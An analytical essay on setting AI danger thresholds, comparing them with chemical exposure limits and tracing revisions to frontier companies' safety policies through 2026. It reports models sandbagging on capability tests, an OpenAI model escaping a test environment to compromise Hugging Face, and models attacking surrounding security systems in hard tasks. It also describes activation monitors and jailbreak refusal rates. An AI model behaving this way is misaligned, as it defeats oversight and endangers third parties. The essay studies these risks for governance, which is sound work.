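Researchers can test a whole cyberattack safely in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network built as a target. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 72% if each step succeeded 99% of the time.

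AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how quickly models have improved. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. As recently as June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had concluded from other ranges that AI systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

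The many-steps model predicts a jump from no successes to nothing but successes. But pass-or-fail scoring also makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a model that gets nine-tenths of the way scores the same as one that never starts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a finer measure for The Last Ones that groups its 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each. Developers who track milestones are more likely to notice that a model is approaching the steep part of the curve.

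AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start, so the result does not show how often it would succeed against a defended company. According to the same article, the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker could afford many attempts at that price, so even a long series of failures is weak reassurance. A model that failed 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate of up to 22%, and an attacker who made ten attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 92% of the time. Against a real company, though, the early failures might alert the defenders.

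### Why a test can miss a dangerous capability

A toxicologist can make a no-effect level more reliable by using more animals, but adding runs or participants will not correct an AI test that fails to bring out the model's full ability.

Weak elicitation is the most familiar cause. On one test of molecular biology in the study by Zhang and colleagues, a model working alone scored 49%, while novices with access to models scored 25%, so the novices evidently did not get the models' best performance. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A trial therefore measures the users' skill with AI as well as the AI itself, and both can improve after it ends. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Test results for autonomous agents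 similarly depend on how long the testers let them work. Some runs on The Last Ones used up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and an agent with a much smaller allowance could fail where it would have succeeded in a longer run.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Researchers have shown that models can *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, on questions about dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses to help because the scenario looks like a test may also seem less capable than it is. If a model instead attacks a simulated network that it would have left alone in reality, the result would fairly measure its ability but overstate how likely it is to attack a real network. Testers can vary how realistic a scenario looks and compare the results, but the comparison will not expose the problem if the model recognises every version as a test.

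Other tests fail because they have become too easy. METR explains that developers used to rely on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions) to rule out danger, because a model that did worse than experts probably could not replace one. OpenAI's o3 then outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. The benchmark can therefore no longer show that a model is safe, although a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since the laboratory trial found no clear uplift from models of that generation. The benchmark also cannot distinguish between two models that both score close to 100%, so a developer might wrongly report that the newer one adds no risk. Even hard tests may soon become too easy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for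 a lot longer".

A test that is too hard hides differences in participants' progress. In the laboratory trial, only about 6% of participants finished, so almost everyone got the same result on the main measure, however far they had progressed.

Even a sound result about AI can quickly go out of date because the models change. Companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. By contrast, an old finding about benzene still applies because the substance is the same in every study.

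### How AI risk differs from a chemical's

The relationship between AI capability and harm can change as people react to what models can do, whereas a chemical's dose-response curve changes little over time. Attackers choose the easiest route, so a safeguard that closes one route may send them to another. More people may also try once success becomes more likely. If a new model doubles the chance of success and this doubles the number of attempts, the number of successful attacks quadruples. Researchers who measured uplift perfectly would still underestimate the harm if they assumed the number of attackers would stay the same.

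Defenders can reduce the risk from a given level of capability. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. If enough of them fix their weaknesses, a model of the same ability will do less harm in two years than it would today, and a threshold set for today's defences will be too strict. But the threshold will be too lenient in the meantime if attackers adopt new models faster than organisations repair their systems.

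The greatest difference is that a single event can be catastrophic. When a solvent makes a few workers in every thousand ill, regulators can count the cases, estimate the curve and lower the limit. Cybercrime is also frequent enough to learn from, with 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024 alone, according to Anterola and colleagues. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Waiting for more attacks would be a terrible way to improve that evidence, and a decade without a catastrophe would barely help distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 0.1% one, because such a decade would occur 90% of the time at the higher risk and 99% of the time at the lower.

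## What the threshold should be measured in

Developers and regulators can't set an AI threshold by counting catastrophes, so they need something they can measure sooner. Regulators faced a similar choice with lead. OSHA's 1978 lead standard limited the lead in factory air to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over eight hours. It also made employers test exposed workers' blood and move those with too much lead to other work. An employer can measure the air before anyone falls ill, but two people at the same bench can absorb very different amounts if one wears a respirator and the other smokes with dusty hands. Construction workers' children can absorb lead from their parents' clothes without breathing the air on the site. Blood tests are a much better guide to harm, but they detect lead only after the body has absorbed it.

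AI thresholds involve the same trade-off between measuring early and measuring something close to harm.

| Quantity | Example of a threshold | When a developer can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations | Before training |
| Prediction loss | Log-perplexity of 0.70 | During the first stage of training |
| Benchmark score | One complete attack on a simulated network | After training |
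| Described capability | "Significantly help" a novice make a weapon | After experts have weighed many tests |
| Rate of progress | Twice the earlier rate | After several models |
| Expected harm | $1 billion a year | Only as an estimate |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangers and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A common estimate for language models is six operations per weight for each token of training text. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,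 which is just over the EU threshold and far below the one in California and New York.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and an auditor can check it against computing records. But the result is only loosely related to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that the same computing power can produce more or less capability, depending on the kind of training. Reasoning training is the clearest example. It teaches a model to work through hard problems and lets it think for longer when someone uses it. California's count includes this later training but counts every operation equally, whatever the stage. The computing power that goes into a model's thinking during use is not part of training.

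A compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both thresholds. A regulator could lower the number every year, but would first have to find out how much more efficient training had become, which requires some other measure of capability.

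Compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine than for judging how dangerous they are. Under the EU AI Act, a developer can argue that a model above the compute threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The threshold therefore works somewhat like the action level for benzene, the level at which employers had to start measuring workers' exposure.

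### Descriptions of capability and benchmark scores

Thresholds worded as descriptions, such as "significantly help", are more closely tied to harm but hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company conceded that, if the wording was read literally, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address. It also found it hard to be confident about whether a model passed the lower threshold, which covers known weapons.

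Companies also base their thresholds on different things. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, so a model can meet one and not the other. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack, in 2 of 10 runs. OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold and no other threshold in its policy applied, so any precautions were the company's own choice.

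OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and this fixed baseline is worth copying. It avoids Kehoe's mistake because the total uplift stays visible however good last year's models were.

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders can test. Their lowest cyber threshold is completing the attack in The Last Ones at least once, with a budget of 100 million tokens. They prefer this to a required success rate because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and they would have to justify any particular percentage. The threshold must specify a fixed budget because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

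Anterola and colleagues also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but this does not guard against a lucky run as they intend. With the method they name, a single success in ten runs already puts the lower end at about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% would complete the attack at least once in 40% of ten-run tests, but in 92% of fifty-run tests. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of runs in advance, which stops a developer from choosing it to suit the result. To exclude lucky runs, though, a regulator would have to require a lower end above some positive percentage and justify that percentage.

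Benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Anterola and colleagues rejected one set of cyber tasks because models already solved about 93% of them. The cyber range The Last Ones was still hard enough in July, but OpenAI's models have since solved a harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The proposal allows for this by including higher thresholds for finding and exploiting real software flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems.

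Tests with the same benchmark name can differ in difficulty. On the full version of CyberGym, which uses 1,507 real software flaws, the best success rate was about 20%, while OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own testing software. Some of that gap may come from GPT-5.5 being a better model, but nobody can tell how much without testing both models on the same version.

Researchers can make a measure last longer by combining many tests into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 60%. The method can place B above A even though B never took the easy test. Researchers can also add harder tests later without starting a new scale. However, a general score does not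 show which dangers have grown, because a model could gain ten points from mathematics alone.

### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds for misuse should ultimately rest on expected harm, which they calculate separately for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals attempt some fraud 1,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the chance of success to 8%, the expected harm becomes 1,200 × 0.08 × $1 million = $96 million, so the model adds $46 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this added harm for who can use the model. They multiply it by 1 if the public has access through the company's servers, by less than 1 if only vetted customers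 have access, and potentially by more than 1 if anyone can download the weights.

One analysis estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of harm a year on top of the $500 billion that cybercrime already causes. It compares this with $1 billion, the amount of damage in a single incident that California's law treats as catastrophic. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a company's safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. Of the release conditions in the calculation, only use inside the company is clearly below $1 billion.

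About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other cheap, common attacks. Defenders also use AI against these attacks, but the calculation doesn't subtract the harm they prevent. Even if they prevented all the harm from these attacks, $18.25 billion would remain, still far above the reference figure.

The comparison is the weaker part. California's figure is for one incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even so, a model would exceed that amount by raising global cybercrime by 0.2 per cent. Many useful technologies probably do that, and the calculation does not count their benefits.

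Most of the inputs are the researchers' own judgements, and better data on total losses would not easily correct them. Estimates of existing cybercrime losses are uncertain by a factor of ten, so an extra $68 billion could go unnoticed. Expected harm is the closest of these measures to what regulators care about, but only very large changes in it can be detected.

Anterola and colleagues therefore do not use the dollar figure as a trigger. They base their lowest threshold on the first complete attacks and would keep it even if the harm estimates changed. The calculation still helps show what to measure next, such as how often criminals pass identity checks or get around a model's filters. It also shows why a developer might reasonably let vetted customers use a model that it should not offer to everyone.

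They divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, but do not estimate the number of attempts or the damage. Existing tests mostly cover planning and some of the technical knowledge. The later physical stages, where the consequences could be greatest, have no agreed tests for AI.

If a model removes all the failures from a planning stage that used to stop half of attackers, and nothing else changes, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds. But the original chance is unknown, so the new one is too. Attackers can also choose between several routes at some stages, so an estimate based on a single route would be too low. The three leading companies describe their lower biological thresholds in similar words, but Anterola and colleagues consider similar wording a weaker basis for a common threshold than an agreed measurement.

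### The rate of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. They do not try to trace a path from capability to harm, so nobody has to foresee what an automated laboratory might do wrong. They consider this test compatible with the wording of all three leading companies' thresholds, and Anthropic's already refers to a doubling in the rate of progress.

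A change in the pace of progress takes time to detect. Suppose an index of capability normally rises by 10 points a year, and each model's score has a typical error of 3 points. The difference between two scores then has a typical error of about 4.2 points. If the pace doubles to 20 points a year, models pull ahead of the old trend by 10 points a year, so the gap takes about ten months to reach twice that 4.2-point error. By then, capability has risen by about 17 points instead of 8.5. A company could delay detection further by testing its strongest internal models late.

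The test also cannot identify the cause of a speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments by a pseudonymous writer, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credited AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. If so, a test for automated research would have given a false alarm.

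Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. A company that worries about capabilities outrunning its safeguards should respond to any acceleration. One that worries about humans losing oversight of AI research needs to know who or what is doing the research. This test would warn neither company if models kept becoming more dangerous at the old rate, because it detects only a break in the trend. The CDC's reference value for lead has a similar weakness, since it is relative to what is normal.

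### The proposal to use prediction loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers can take before a model is finished. They train language models in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

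loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses and what he expects next.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
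| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities expected |

These differences look small, but the loss has recently begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Reinforcement learning cannot explain this acceleration, because it is done after pretraining. Automated research might explain it, but so might more computing power or better data.

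Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. If he is right, a limit on loss could protect against dangers nobody has thought to test for. A developer who relies on descriptions of capability has to imagine a danger before writing a threshold for it. Pachocki admits he does not know what will appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed "common limits" on capability, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. To go further, they would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. His *An Alien Mind*, published that September, had reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. He had also called for company policies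 to become "widely mandated safety bars".

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed a similar idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to people, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if developers wait until they reach a limit to decide what evidence would raise it, but too harsh if they write this down beforehand, as Pachocki suggests. Perplexity is also an awkward measure of what Altman and Brockman want to limit, because a loss of 0.70 does not measure how smart a model is compared with a person.

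### What prediction loss leaves out

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to the idea of an AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

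OpenAI's curve shows the same gap over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Some of this flatness may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during those years and may not have corrected for it.

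That division also makes companies hard to compare. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one company splits the passage into 1,500 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 2,000 shorter tokens, its loss per token is 0.60, and it appears far ahead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit for this reason. Kaplan likewise compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, since each uses its own data and units. An independent body could fix this problem by testing all the models on the same unpublished text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

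Cheating would be harder to prevent, because a company facing a limit wants its model to look weak, whereas companies usually want high scores. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a company could choose training data that worsened the loss more subtly. Auditors would need to read the training code and perhaps train the model a little further to see what it could really do.

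Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore slow progress while making each step riskier.

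How much a cap on loss would slow progress is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that downloadable reasoning models with the same loss improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into the training that remained unrestricted.

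Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki did not name a third party. They worry more that researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, and that a company that left the agreement could then use them to catch up very quickly. They would therefore restrict research on those methods too.

Kaplan would track loss together with the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. OSHA's lead standard similarly combined measurements of lead in the air and in workers' blood. Developers can use compute and loss to identify early which models need close examination, but the decision about safeguards should depend mainly on tests of the finished model, because these tests also reflect what it learned after pretraining.

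## How AI companies have changed their thresholds

METR lists plans for regular updates among the common elements of frontier safety policies. Anthropic keeps a change log for its policy, usually with a reason for each revision, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind explain their revisions in announcements. Readers can therefore follow changes to AI thresholds much as they can follow changes to the limits for lead or benzene. But these records contain only the reasons the companies chose to give, and a company that found a threshold too expensive would be unlikely to say so.

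In the table, "tighter" means more models need safeguards, or need them sooner, and "looser" means the opposite. Few of the thresholds contain a number, so some labels rest on judgement.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Autonomous replication prompts more tests, not stronger safeguards | Less dangerous than first thought | Looser |
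| October 2024 | Anthropic | No fixed buffer below the thresholds | Tests too imprecise | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | New threshold for AI research | Progress could outrun safety work | Tighter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for state weapons programmes | Clarity about what needs more than ASL-3 | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No Low or Medium level | Little practical use | Redefined |
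| April 2025 | OpenAI | No threshold for persuasion | Other rules cover it | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Misuse could cause severe harm | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Strictest measures become recommendations to the industry | One company cannot achieve them alone | Looser |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | – | Tighter |
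| May 2026 | Anthropic | New wording for novel weapons | Closer fit to the threat | Looser |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic | New wording for automated research | Old wording ambiguous | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Critical safeguards begin before proof of Critical capability | Early tests of Astra | Tighter in practice |

### Second thoughts about the first thresholds

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each once had a threshold that covered autonomous replication, and all have since removed or downgraded it. Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint in October 2024, Google DeepMind left it out of the second version of its framework in February 2025, and OpenAI moved it to a list of subjects for further research in April 2025. Their agreement makes the decision more credible, although all three had a commercial interest in having fewer thresholds.

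In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a numerical buffer from its 2023 policy. The buffer was measured in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. Testers were to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of 6 below the dangerous level, and to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. If a model fell just short of triggering the alarm, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so the buffer would give about ten months' warning.

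Anthropic explained that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to provide the sixfold buffer. The new policy called for informal estimates instead. Toxicologists could not justify their factors of 10 precisely either, but they kept them because some margin seemed prudent. Anthropic could have kept a rough buffer for the same reason. Zvi had already argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that internet users will get more out of a released model than any test team can, so a threshold must allow for abilities the testers failed to demonstrate.

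Anthropic's October 2024 revision raised the burden of proof. The company now had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, whereas before it only had to run a fixed list of tests. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower one is full automation of entry-level research, and the higher one is a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of safeguards before it had models at the level below because, it said, dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

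A company can also loosen a policy by changing what a threshold triggers. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to cause this than theft. That is plausible for this threat, but Anthropic weakened the requirement just before it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

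OpenAI made its main revision in April 2025. Its 2023 framework had rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the company could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or below. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post by a supporter of such policies, expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in that version. OpenAI instead removed the Low and Medium levels, which left safeguards without a written target. The 2025 framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether safeguards meet this standard, and the company's leadership decides.

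OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, on which it had rated GPT-4o Medium the year before. It planned to deal with persuasion through other rules, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published for legal compliance.

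### Acting on a danger that tests cannot exclude

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that any model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. It did so because the evidence was unclear, a situation it later called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials did not help much, because more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

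OpenAI used the same standard for Astra in August 2026. Under this standard, a company acts when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, rather than waiting for proof.

Suppose a threshold is a 50% success rate at breaking into well-defended networks, and a model succeeds in 3 of 10 test runs. The best estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%, so the company cannot rule out 50% and must act. If the model had succeeded in 30 of 100 runs, the interval would run from 21% to 40%, and the company would not have to act. Like the lower bound on a benchmark dose, this standard gives a developer that wants fewer restrictions a reason to run a larger test.

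Neither company has stated how sure it must be before it considers a danger ruled out. The standard also becomes less useful as tests become too easy, because a company whose models pass every test cannot use those tests to rule out any danger.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Unlike with biological weapons, it did not treat the threshold as crossed. It did publish a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report covered much of what the threshold would have required.

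The current policy places the burden of proof differently for different dangers. The threshold for automated research applies "if we determine" that a model meets it, so the company can carry on while it is unsure. The threshold for sabotage applies as soon as it is "plausible" that an AI system could do irreversible damage, which calls for caution even before the company knows whether the system could.

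### Astra from suspicion to release

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. So when OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it had to decide which work its own staff could continue doing with the model.

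An earlier incident made this more urgent. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed-off test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

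On 18 August OpenAI described its new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the staff on duty. This applies the "cannot rule out" standard to a single piece of work, because staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

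By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known software flaws. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this test Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

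These examples cover only a few systems, but one of the two definitions of Critical requires attacks on "many". OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have relied on the other definition, which concerns new kinds of attack on hardened targets. If it stretched the wording, it did so in the cautious direction.

OpenAI had already begun to lift its restrictions. On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had paused, under new security requirements. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about 1 request in 12. If ten attempts were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded, so OpenAI also relies on filters and monitoring.

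OpenAI also tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra to the public later in September. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The public version came with restrictions, and at first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

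The Critical rating delayed Astra by weeks and limited who could use part of it, but it did not stop OpenAI from developing or selling the model. This is consistent with the framework, which requires stronger safeguards for Critical models but does not ban them. However, Critical is the highest level, so the framework has no further threshold for models much more dangerous than Astra.

OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This would fill part of the gap above Critical because it would apply whether or not a model had crossed another threshold. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

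### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

GovAI notes that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed Anthropic to keeping risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry.

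Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds were too ambiguous, and American politics had turned against regulation. It also doubted that one company could meet the requirements at the highest levels on its own. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and said it would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

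Critics saw Anthropic as abandoning its central promise. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* says Anthropic walked back its pledge to pause. The timing supports the critics. The pledge constrained Anthropic little while its models were clearly below the higher thresholds, and the company replaced it two weeks after reporting how hard it had become to rule out that a model had reached one of them. Anthropic openly writes that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached those levels, but outsiders cannot rely on a commitment that a company may withdraw shortly before it applies.

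Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

The new policy also adds requirements, including regular risk reports and public safety goals. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These measures give outsiders more to judge the company by. A promise that no company could keep would also not have protected anyone. Even so, the rewrite loosened the policy, because the duty to delay once applied regardless of competitors and now applies only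 in certain competitive situations. A later revision clarifies that Anthropic may still pause in others.

The rewrite also dropped the threshold for automating entry-level research, a capability Anthropic was finding hard to rule out. The sabotage threshold partly replaces it by calling for a similar argument that the company's AI systems will not undermine its work. The two weapons thresholds now mention only chemical and biological weapons, while the company's earlier plans also covered radiological and nuclear ones.

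### New wording for weapons and automated research

In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons. Many models already met the old threshold on a literal reading of "significantly help". The new threshold is higher because a model has to be able to "functionally substitute" for a scarce expert. A model that saved a team of specialists six months of reading would help them significantly, but it would not replace the world-leading scientist they needed to recruit.

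Anthropic says the new wording better describes the threat it is concerned about. That may be true, since even a good search engine can significantly help an expert. But when a company changes a threshold soon after its models arguably cross it, outsiders have to trust the company's account of what the old wording meant.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research twice since the rewrite. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the growth in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to meet.

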